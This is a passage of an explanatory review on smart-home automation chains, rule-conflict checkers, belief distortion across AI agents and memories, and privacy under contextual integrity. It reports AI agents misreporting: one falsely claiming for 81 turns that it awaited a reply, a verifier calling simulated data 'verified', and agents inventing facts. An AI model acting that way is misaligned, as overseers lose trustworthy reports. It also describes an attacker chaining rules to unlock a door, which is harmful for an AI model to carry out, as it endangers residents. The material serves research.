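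But their study can't show that chains are rare, because they judged each rule separately. About 40 of the rules they still considered risky started an automation in another service, which makes them the most likely to begin a chain, and the researchers could not see what those automations did next.

Measuring how often chains cause trouble would require collecting all the rules from many homes, along with the position of every device. Hsu and colleagues did something like this for one home with 85 devices and about 70 rules. One rule turned on "home" mode when any family member arrived. Another disarmed the security cameras when that mode came on, and many of the alarms did not work in that mode. A single false arrival could therefore turn off much of the home's security. The researchers had in mind an attacker who tampers with a presence sensor, but presence detectors are wrong so often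 that an ordinary error like the one at Disneyland might have the same effect.

### How software looks for bad combinations

Seventy rules make 2,415 pairs, too many to check by hand, so several research groups have built tools that search for bad combinations before they happen. Many of these tools use *model checking*. The tool describes the home as a *state*, a list of the current value of every device (door locked, camera on, TV off). Each rule becomes a permitted step from one state to another. The user or the researchers specify which states are bad, and the tool searches the states the home can reach from its present one. If it finds a bad state, it can report the steps that led there.

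Hsu and colleagues give the example of an invented home whose camera is supposed to film everyone who comes in. One rule turns on the outside light and the camera when the owner's car gets near. A second unlocks the door when the camera comes on. A third turns off the camera when the outside light goes off. An attacker who can fake the car's location and control the light bulb can use the fake location to turn on the camera, which unlocks the door. The attacker then switches off the bulb, which turns off the camera. The door is now unlocked and the camera isn't recording, although the attacker had no direct control over either.

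Home automations are hard to check because they have so many possible states. Ten devices that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and 85 have about 4 × 10²⁵. SafeChain, a tool built by Hsu and colleagues, leaves out devices that cannot affect the result and merges states that are equivalent for the rules being checked. It can check 300 rules in under a second, while an ordinary model checker could take more than 15 minutes. This is fast enough to repeat the search every second with new sensor readings, so SafeChain only has to predict the temperature a moment ahead.

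The results of a search depend on how accurately it models the home. If nobody enters how fast a heater warms a room, iRuler's model raises the temperature by one unit per step while the heater is on. The tool can then find that the heater might cause the window to open, but not whether that heater could ever warm that room enough for this to happen.

When a user installs a new app, HomeGuard, a tool from Chi and colleagues, extracts the rules from the app's code and checks whether they could interfere with rules already in the home. If so, it warns the user, who can keep the app, remove it or change its settings. HomeGuard also stores the pairs of rules that a user has chosen to keep, because a later app might extend one of them into a longer chain. It correctly extracted the rules from 124 of 146 SmartThings apps before the researchers fixed its handling of the special cases it had missed.

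### What SHACR adds

SHACR, the system from Marghalani and colleagues, gives a language model a *knowledge graph*, a map of the home that records which room each device is in, what each rule does, and what each device physically affects. In the vacuum example, the graph links the running vacuum to the motion sensor in the hall. This link lets the model trace how the cleaning schedule leads to the unlocked door and explain it to the resident.

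SHACR then proposes a repair from a short list of permitted changes, which includes adding a condition but not deleting a rule. A sensible repair might block the unlock rule while the vacuum is running. The resident must approve the repair before it takes effect.

The researchers tested the system on 203 rules, 88 of them involved in a conflict, in a simulated building with 70 apartments. They also ran the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the text of the rules without the map. For comparison, they rebuilt an older checker called IoTC², which looks for contradictory commands.

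| Method | Conflicting rules found, of 88 | Harmless rules flagged, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC² | 38 | 14 |
| Language model with rule text | 42 | 14 |
| The same, with seven worked examples | 53 | 19 |
| SHACR (language model with map) | 70 | 20 |
| SHACR, with seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

The map made most of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a newer one might guess more of the links from the rule text, but no model can work out from that text which plug the camera uses.

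SHACR's perfect score for false alarms is probably optimistic for real homes, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose four of the seven examples to correct the kinds of false alarm SHACR had raised, then tested it on the same building. Without the examples, SHACR caught 89% of direct contradictions and 77% of conflicts that ran through a series of devices, but only 52% of those that ran through heat, light or other conditions in a room.

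The warnings also look more reliable in the test because 43% of its rules were in conflict. If only 5% of a household's rules were in conflict and SHACR made errors at the same rates as it did when given no examples, about one warning in five would identify a real conflict. The same base-rate problem makes an "away" report unreliable in a house that is rarely empty.

To work in a real home, SHACR would also need an accurate map. It builds its map partly from device documentation and rule text, which are unlikely to show that a particular vacuum drives past a particular sensor. Someone would have to add that link, and a resident who knew to add it might already have noticed the problem.

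SHACR's repairs remain largely untested because the evaluation measured only how well it finds conflicts. After a repair, the system checks whether two rules still give contradictory commands to the same device. The rules for the vacuum and the lock never gave such commands, so the repair could pass this check even if the vacuum could still open the door.

### When a language model chooses the action

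All these tools use a list of written rules to predict what follows a trigger. But *SMH-Bench* describes a shift in home assistants from interpreting commands to making decisions based on context, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) proposes agents that coordinate devices and help users find faulty automations. Such an agent might turn off a plug on Monday because electricity is expensive and leave it on the next day because of something in the user's calendar, even though no rule connects the calendar to the plug.

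A model checker could assume that the agent may do anything its tools permit at any moment. But if the agent can unlock the door, the search will reach "door unlocked, nobody home" in one step, whatever the other rules are. Every home with such an agent would get the same warning, and users would learn nothing from it. The checker could instead assume that the agent will only repeat what it has done before, but it would then miss new combinations, which are the ones it needs to find.

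The tools can still check any rule that an agent writes to run later, just as they check other rules. This seems worth doing, since even the best models in *SMH-Bench* often set up automations wrongly. A checker could also trace what an action would trigger through the home's fixed rules before the agent performs it. If the agent is about to turn off the living-room plug, for example, a map like SHACR's could show that the camera will turn off too.

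That works only for the connections the map includes. In the "away" chain, a checker with access to the rules of the hub and the vacuum's app could show in advance that leaving the house starts the vacuum, but not that it cancels a delivery, because no rule connects the two. The assistant chose to cancel the delivery itself, and the courier's agent, which belongs to another company, may also choose its own next step.

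## How does a mistaken belief change as it passes between AI agents?

A trigger-action rule passes on a status such as "away" unchanged. An agent built on a language model writes a new message each time, so it can add a detail, drop a "probably" or leave out where the information came from. In the "away" chain, the hub's status might reach the courier's agent as "the customer is traveling this week."

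### Why multiplying error rates misleads

People often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. If each step is right with probability *p* and all *n* steps must be right, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When each step is 95% reliable, a chain of five steps succeeds 77% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 60%.

This formula assumes that the steps fail independently, but agents that run on the same model or read the same wrong status tend to fail on the same requests. If all five steps failed on the same 5% of requests, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. If no two steps failed on the same request, it would succeed 75% of the time. For ten steps, the range is 50% to 95%.

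The formula also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Suppose each step introduces an error into 5% of correct messages but corrects 20% of the wrong ones. Then 85% of messages are correct after five steps and 81% after ten. The share never falls below 80%, however long the chain, because at that level each step corrects as many messages as it corrupts.

How many mistakes later agents repair depends on what they can check. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that mistakes in software surface quickly because a program can test the result, while early errors in long-term planning compound because there is nothing to check the plan against. A belief about a user is often closer to the planning case. The courier's agent, for example, cannot see into the resident's hall.

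A chain of models can reduce unsupported statements without making the answers more accurate. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models respond in turn to the same prompt, with each model seeing everything the earlier ones had written. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported statements fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

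Finally, the formula counts each step as either right or wrong, so it can't describe a mistake that grows. A false "traveling this week" is a bigger error than a false "away" because it could affect a whole week of deliveries.

### What a handover leaves out

A belief can also become more dangerous when its source is lost, even if its content stays the same. Suppose one agent logs an amount of 500 and notes that it came from the user, but the next agent receives only the amount. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar loss when plugins (add-on tools) hand work to one another. The last service in the chain receives only the identity of the software that runs the plugins, not that of the plugin that made the first request. The paper lists possible threats, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

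The missing source matters because the second agent should treat the number differently depending on where it came from. If the user typed 500, it is an instruction. If it came from a shop's web page, it is a price someone else set, and if the first agent worked it out from past spending, it is an inference. Without the source, the second agent can't tell which it is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same loss in stored memories and adds that checking the wording later cannot recover the source.

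A log of which agent called which would only partly solve this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. In the "away" chain, a log might show that the cancellation followed the hub's message, which would explain the cancellation but would not be evidence that the house was empty. The paper reviews 71 works and finds no benchmark that tests the complete chain of such records.

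### One claim, five models

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how claims change as agents repeatedly pass them on. They used only claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents in turn, and each agent had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next one. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had nothing to verify it against.

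The five models were small ones that anyone can download: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. One chain used all five in that order, and five others each used a single model throughout. Every claim went through each chain three times.

A separate language model then checked whether each output implied the original claim and whether the original claim implied the output. If both were true, the output counted as equivalent. If only the first was true, the agent had added something. The researchers chose the cut-offs for these judgments using 145 examples whose labels a person had checked.

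| After agent | Five different models: still equivalent | Same model throughout: still equivalent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% (Qwen) | 74.7% |
| 2 | 90.3% (Gemma) | 68.9% |
| 3 | 79.3% (Llama) | 65.8% |
| 4 | 41.6% (Mistral) | 64.0% |
| 5 | 31.3% (Granite) | 62.7% |

The compounding formula overestimates how many claims survive in the mixed chain and underestimates how many survive in the same-model chains. If every agent in the mixed chain had preserved claims as well as the first one did, 72% would have survived all five (0.935⁵), but only 31% did. The same calculation for the same-model chains predicts 23%, but 63% survived.

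In the mixed chain, more than half of the total loss came at the fourth agent, Mistral. This may be because Mistral alters claims more than the other models do, or because of the text it received from Llama. Cao and Dou never changed the order of the models, so their results can't show which explanation is right. In the same-model chains, most of the loss came at the first agent, perhaps because a model makes fewer changes to text it has already rewritten in its own style. The average combines models that probably differ a lot, since Qwen kept 93.5% of claims on its first attempt while the five models together kept 74.7%.

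By the end of the mixed chain, 29% of outputs kept the claim and added to it, 21% contradicted it, 12% lost it, and 7% kept only part of it. On average, 59% of the separate statements in the final text had no support in the original claim or the evidence, up from 6% after the first agent. These figures don't measure whether the outputs were true, because an unsupported original claim may itself be false and an output that contradicts it may be correct.

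Cao and Dou then repeated the experiment, giving each agent a structured provenance record containing the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and a history of its transmission. After five agents, 95.7% of claims in the mixed chain and 97.0% in the same-model chains were still equivalent to the original. The share of unsupported statements in the mixed chain fell from 59% to 3%.

The agents did not always keep the record intact. Mistral preserved the meaning of 95.8% of the claims but returned complete provenance in only 64.6% of its outputs. Granite, which came next, scored 99.9%, but the test checked each agent only against the record it had been given, so a high score at the last step doesn't mean the provenance survived every step.

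The change of format may explain part of the improvement. In the first experiment, agents wrote a plain-text summary, which invites rewording. In the second, they filled in a form with a separate field for the claim, which they could copy. A fairer comparison would have included a chain that used the same form without the source and support status. The researchers also didn't test the parts of the record separately, so it isn't clear which parts helped.

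The results may not carry over to newer and larger models, or to claims about users. A model has more chances to add dates and names from its training data to an encyclopedia claim than to a status like "away". Copying a belief faithfully also doesn't protect the user if the belief was wrong to begin with. If the resident is asleep upstairs, a chain of agents that preserves "away" perfectly would score 100% on this test but still cancel the delivery.

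### How a remark becomes a fact about the user

Assistants also pass beliefs to their own later sessions. Many keep a memory, in which a model condenses past conversations into short notes that the assistant reads weeks later. Several experiments on these memories use claims an assistant might store about its user or a colleague, rather than encyclopedia claims like Cao and Dou's.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority*, based on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. In one history of each pair, the user made a claim directly, while in the other, the same claim came from another source, such as a third party's report, and the user never adopted it. Both histories could produce the same note, such as "The user lives in Seattle," but only the user's own statement would justify changing the address on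 an account.

The researchers combined each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims gained more authority than their source justified. The other combination avoided this by leaving out every claim that the user hadn't made.

The average was also low because the models left out most of the claims that users had not made. They omitted 74% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their source or uncertainty intact, and turned 17.8% into notes that implied too much authority. About two-thirds of the claims they kept therefore gained authority. When the researchers marked a claim as something to remember, the overall share that gained authority rose to 55.8%. Instructions to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty lowered it to 9.9%.

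Zhan and colleagues next gave models notes without a source and asked them to carry out a related task. The models took the action matching the note in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of the cases where they should have. The rates were nearly equal because nothing in the notes distinguished the two kinds of case. Describing the source in a sentence lowered the rate of wrong actions only to 40.5%. A correct structured label, which classified each note by the authority behind it, lowered the rate to 5.8% without making the models less likely to take the right actions. This suggests that provenance helps more as a separate field than as part of the prose. Software could go further and block actions when provenance is missing.

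A belief can lose its uncertainty in the same way it loses its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two widely used memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations that mentioned early on that a colleague named Alice was an administrator, a status she later lost. When the conversation included the change, both products updated their notes, and an agent that controlled access granted her nothing she shouldn't have. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products stored the old remark as a plain fact. The agent then granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other, although it should have refused them. These errors occurred without any attack on the system, because the remark had once been true and the notes didn't show how old it was.

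Kwon also varied the wording of the false note. All five models granted 81% of requests when the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator. When it said she was "probably" one, they granted between 0% and 40%. Naming a source usually made little difference. These were small, constructed scenarios (the test of outdated remarks used only four conversations per condition), so the pattern matters more than the percentages. Similarly, an assistant might store "I might be away this weekend" as "user is away this weekend," and a later step would probably treat it as settled.

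When the agent could also consult a second source, a staff directory with Alice's real status, none of the three models tested made a wrong grant. Kwon's directory was always correct, but a household's second source might not be. As with presence detectors, the second source would also have to be independent of the first. A calendar entry that the assistant created from the same remark would add no new evidence.

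Sometimes the user never expressed a view. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an assistant makes a suggestion and the user ignores it. For instance, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking, and the user changes the subject. Weeks later, a pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and ask otherwise.

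The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios, with matched histories in which the user either accepted or ignored the same suggestion. They tested four small models with several kinds of memory. No combination of model and memory acted correctly in both histories for more than 23% of the pairs. They also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored ignored suggestions, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. An assistant that asked, "Shall I cancel deliveries when you're out?" and got no answer could later find the cancellation listed among its user's preferences.

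The conversations were synthetic and the actions simulated, but users often ignore suggestions. Chen and colleagues found that users did not take up 24% of the assistant's proposals in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

Better storage alone would not solve the problem. When models were given the entire conversation, 71% of their errors occurred even though the relevant evidence was accessible. Stating whether the user had accepted each suggestion helped much more. One DeepSeek model handled 73% of the pairs correctly with this information, compared with 7% when given only the suggestions.

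### Contrary evidence that nobody used

Teams of agents also overlook evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent in a simulated company that had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner," sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It twice saw something on the screen that could have revealed the mistake.

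The study traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, then for any evidence against it. Half of the errors appeared in the first 18% of the run. The most common kinds were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). Agents typically reused the mistake about five times before the failure became visible.

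Some errors arose in the first handover. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never saw the question it was supposed to answer.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

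An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed the next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same problem returned in another form. In the "away" chain, for example, an agent might rebook the parcel for tomorrow while the hub still reports that nobody is home.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguard would have caught each error most directly. They chose provenance most often, in 20 runs, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected the invented facts. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught errors in the most runs overall, 74%. The researchers did not test these judgments by rerunning the tasks with the safeguards in place.

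The language model Claude did all the annotation, and the study does not report comparing its labels with those of human annotators using the same protocol. For an earlier study, people had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The starting point Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of these, although the two labels had slightly different definitions.

The choice of runs limits the 88% figure more seriously. The sample included only failed runs, so it left out any run that succeeded because an agent noticed a contradiction and corrected the error. Suppose agents acted on contrary evidence nine times out of ten, and the run succeeded every time they did. A sample of failures would contain only the tenth case, and agents would appear to always ignore the evidence. The study can therefore show what happens in failed runs, but not how often agents overlook contrary evidence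 in general.

### When checking is nobody's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by running the same tasks with teams and with single agents, whatever the result. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. In the basic setup, the programmers shared a folder of files but could not message one another.

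One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that each finished program caught.

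With three of the models, teams wrote programs that were much less safe than those single agents wrote. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. Two less capable models had gaps of 1 and 5 points. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

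The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams did. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the difference to about 4 points, so the behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference.

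This explanation fits the sepsis task better than the recommender, where the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. It also relies on behavior that the researchers observed but didn't assign, so teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways. Their experiments with remedies provide stronger evidence, because there they changed the setup themselves:

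| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| A safety lead plus a written safety document | The most reliable; usually brought teams close to single agents on both programming tasks |
| A safety lead alone | Often large, but uneven across models |
| A safety document alone | Modest and inconsistent |
| A group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis task with two models, but unreliable |
| Agents reviewing each other's work, even with safety instructions | Unreliable |
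| Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making agents' individual decisions more cautious. It did not lead them to test more or find more problems. With both measures, Opus 4.6 narrowed the gap on the recommender but was still 8 points behind.

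Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent on an ethics scale, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most other models. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

In the "away" chain, too, no system has the job of finding out whether the resident is home. Appointing a lead with authority over the whole chain would be hard, because the hub, the assistant and the courier's agent may belong to three companies. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach. The most practical choice would be to make the assistant responsible for checking, since it can read both the hub's status and the delivery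 notice, but it would still need to know what the hub had based "away" on.

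## What have users and the people around them agreed to?

Even if the assistant in the "away" chain had checked and found the house empty, it would still have used presence data to deal with a courier, although the resident had agreed to presence detection only for heating. But the resident also chose to connect the assistant to the hub, and a company could argue that this choice covered whatever the assistant did with the hub's data.

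### What connecting an account settles

The resident connected the assistant to the hub to switch the lights by voice. Home platforms often grant access to a device or a whole account without recording what the access is for, so the same connection may also let the assistant read everything the hub reports. When Matt Robb chose "Allow Always", what Meta's system recorded similarly differed from what he had in mind.

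A longer permission screen might not close that gap. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer notices can't fix the problem with asking people to read a notice and consent, because this approach assumes they can understand every relevant fact when they agree. In a connected home, some of those facts don't exist yet. The resident may buy the robot vacuum a year later, the assistant's maker may add the ability to handle deliveries, or a newer model may draw conclusions from the hub's records that the old one couldn't.

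### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, had already proposed a different test, *contextual integrity*. Under this test, passing information on violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient may properly tell a doctor about an illness, but passing that information to the patient's boss could break those norms. Privacy in this sense doesn't require secrecy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls contextual integrity perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

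According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a full description of an information flow must include the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is one such condition, and others include confidentiality, a court's warrant and a sale. Changing any of the five elements can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

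In the "away" chain, the information is always about the resident, but the other four change. The last row adds a flow that the original chain did not include:

| Sender | Recipient | Information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Thermostat | The house is empty now | The resident agreed, for heating |
| Hub | Vacuum's app | The house is empty now | A ready-made rule in the app |
| Assistant | Courier's agent | A cancelled delivery, which suggests that nobody is home | None that the resident chose |
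| Vacuum's maker | Home insurer | A year of cleaning times, which show when the house is usually empty | A clause in a privacy policy |

The resident could reasonably agree to tell the thermostat that the house is empty, since it needs that information to save energy. They could also reasonably object to an insurer receiving the pattern of absences, even if every "away" was true, because the insurer could use it to raise the premium.

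The five parameters leave out what the recipient does with the information. For example, an assistant that is entitled to read the hub's status for one task may then use it for another. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded by a colleague's suggestion to add use as a sixth parameter. The case for adding it is stronger in a chain of systems, because each system can hold a fact properly and still use it for a purpose the person never considered.

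Contextual integrity also applies to inferences. Companies commonly treat permission to use data as permission to use what they infer from it. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. She argues that the norms for raw data don't automatically extend to the inference, and that a company may need to handle the raw data more strictly because of what it reveals. By that reasoning, the vacuum's maker should protect the cleaning log as carefully as it would a list of the times the resident was out.

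The theory is weak in new settings because it favors established norms by default, and there is no established norm for what a home hub may tell a courier. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no earlier counterpart. She proposes judging them by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting, but two careful people could still reach different verdicts. She also concedes that an established norm may simply suit whoever holds power, which is a concern in a household where the person who paid for the camera decides where it points.

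### Which flows people accept

Researchers can at least find out what norms people hold now. For *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) combined the five parameters into 3,840 descriptions of information flows, such as a sleep monitor sending its owner's sleeping habits to a doctor if the owner has consented. They recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 1,731 who passed an attention check. Each person rated 82 flows from "completely unacceptable" (−2) to "completely acceptable" (2).

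| Condition | Average score, depending on the recipient |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| In an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The recipient uses it for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition with a positive average for every recipient. Permission in a privacy policy had much less effect, and the average stayed negative for eight of the nine recipient groups. When the researchers stated no condition, only other devices in the home scored above zero.

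That seems to favor linking devices, but Apthorpe and colleagues warn that the receiving device may pass the information on. A sensor may send the owner's location to a phone in the same room, which most people accept, and the phone may then send it to a manufacturer's server, which they may not accept. Similarly, in the "away" chain, a thermostat can act on the hub's status without the information leaving the building, but the vacuum's app and the assistant probably run on company servers. The resident sees a device in the hall and may not realize that a company elsewhere has received the message.

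The survey's high scores for consent show that people value it, but not that they would count pressing "connect" as giving it. A respondent who reads "if its owner has given consent" probably imagines an owner who understood the question. One participant pointed out afterwards that a customer can consent by ticking a box beside a policy they haven't read. The survey's respondents were younger and better educated than the US population, and they answered before assistants built on language models existed.

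### How context changes concern

*If This Context Then That Concern* (Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues, 2022) examined people's concerns about whole automations. The researchers chose 49 popular smart-home applets from IFTTT, all of which they thought carried some privacy or security risk. They recruited 386 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 353. Each person read plain descriptions of seven applets and rated their concern about using each one from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

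The average level of concern was 2.42, and "not at all" was the most common answer, at 41%. People worried more about applets that explicitly sent their location to an online service (3.26) than about the rest (2.24). They were much less concerned about indirect clues. One applet sent an email whenever the thermostat was set to "away," which would give anyone with access to the mailbox a record of when the house was empty. In 68% of responses, people were slightly concerned or not concerned at all.

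Saeidi and colleagues then asked about particular circumstances, such as a device in the bedroom, an applet running at night or a visitor watching the result. Every participant became more concerned about at least one of them. Part of this increase could come from the method, because the researchers compared the first rating with the highest of four later ones. Even if people answered somewhat at random, the highest of the four would usually exceed the first.

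A comparison among the later ratings avoids that problem. Average concern about who could use an applet was 2.16 for a spouse, 2.29 for children, 2.67 for visitors and 3.02 for outsiders. People distinguish between recipients, as contextual integrity predicts, but they may need a prompt to think about recipients at all. The usual installation screen names a trigger and an action but gives no such prompt.

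### Whether people foresee what a device can infer

People can hardly agree to inferences they don't know are possible. Participants in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) worried about cameras and microphones, but several doubted that other devices posed a risk. They didn't know that software can infer sensitive facts from the indoor temperature or from when the front door opens. Such data can reveal when people are home, working or asleep. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, interviewed 40 smart-home users and also found that their ideas of how devices collect and use data varied and were often unclear.

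*Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 people in the UK. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a recording of someone's voice can reveal information about their health.

Those two results rely on what people say they know. *Beyond PII* (2025) instead tested participants by having them read short pieces of text and estimate which personal attributes a language model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. An assistant with access to a mailbox has far more text to work from, so its user is probably less able to predict what it will infer.

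Consent still has value, because a person can agree to a purpose, such as saving on heating, without understanding the statistics behind presence detection. But a permission that covers "data from this device" requires them to agree in advance to every conclusion a system might later draw from that data, which they cannot do.

### People who never agreed

Apthorpe and colleagues asked only about a device's owner, to keep the survey short. In a home with two residents, "away" means both are out, so a resident who agrees to share that status also discloses the other's absence. Children live with settings their parents chose. A guest may not know which devices are recording, and can usually do little about it except ask the host or leave.

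Whoever installed the devices and holds the account often controls them. This imbalance is clearest where the home is also somebody else's workplace. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) studied nannies, caregivers and cleaners in the UK who used AI-driven devices both in their employers' homes and in their own. Employers controlled the devices and set the rules on surveillance, even when the worker lived in the home. Participants also often encountered more advanced AI at work than at home, especially in cameras. A live-in nanny can object to a camera in the kitchen, but she would have to raise it with the person who pays her wages.

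Partners can be in a similar position, or a worse one. News reports have described people using smart-home devices to abuse a partner. The account holder can change the temperature, turn the lights on at night or check remotely whether the other person has gone out. An account holder who moves out and keeps the password may still be able to do this. The reports can't establish how often this happens, but they show why a system shouldn't treat the account holder's consent as the household's, since the person giving the abusive commands is an authorized user.

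Assistants extend the problem to people who have never entered the house. Simple automations already did this to some extent, since some of the IFTTT rules that Cobb and colleagues collected saved other people's text messages. An assistant with access to a mailbox can also summarize what a friend wrote, infer something about the friend and use that inference weeks later in a message to someone else.

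Regulators have begun to object to the access that agents get through email and messaging. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (December 4, 2026) describes this access as unprecedented in scale. It adds that people who write to an agent's user are "likely to have no knowledge" of the agent or of what it may do with their data. The commission leads the supervision of several global technology companies under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so its view matters outside Ireland.

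According to the Data Protection Commission, several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents. The Commission told them this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about training on health information and other specially protected data.

These commitments protect a friend's email from becoming training material, but they don't stop an assistant from reading it and acting on it. The regulator states that the issues in its statement are specific to model training, and that it is still assessing other problems with agents. It hasn't yet settled whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to draw conclusions about the people who write to that user. (Consent is in any case only one of the legal grounds on which a company can process personal data.)

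There is some evidence about what users and the people around them would accept. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, gave 169 American adults scenarios in which someone passes on private information, such as a friend's recent traumatic experience. Some participants imagined being the sender, some the recipient and some the person the information was about. The sender was human in half the conditions, and in the other half an AI assistant shared the information automatically. For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which varied in how detailed they were and how easily a reader could identify the person they described.

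Using an AI assistant made no significant difference to acceptance overall, but it made people less tolerant of messages that identified someone. One participant, imagining a friend's assistant telling a mutual friend about their trauma, accepted the two vague versions of the message and rejected the two detailed ones.

Disagreement between people is a larger problem for anyone designing a default. Two people given the same scenario, role and type of sender agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered at random. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios that break common privacy norms, so people would probably agree more about ordinary messages. Still, an assistant that follows the average preference would often get a particular friend's wishes wrong.

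### One agent each, or one for everyone?

A household could give each person an agent to defend their wishes, or everyone could share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements, using up to five models, in 77 simulated scenarios where several people competed for something limited. Either a single coordinator received everyone's requests, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

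The scenarios closest to family life involved groups of 4 to 16 people sharing a food order with a spending cap or splitting the cost of a booking. One person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In nine of these 25 scenarios, the request concerned safety, as when someone had to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

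Timing explains part of the difference. In runs where the agents placed an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent responsible at least 94% of the time, but that agent had received it by the time it acted in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Agents that had received the request honored it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that hadn't. So agents still failed to honor about a third or more of the requests they had received.

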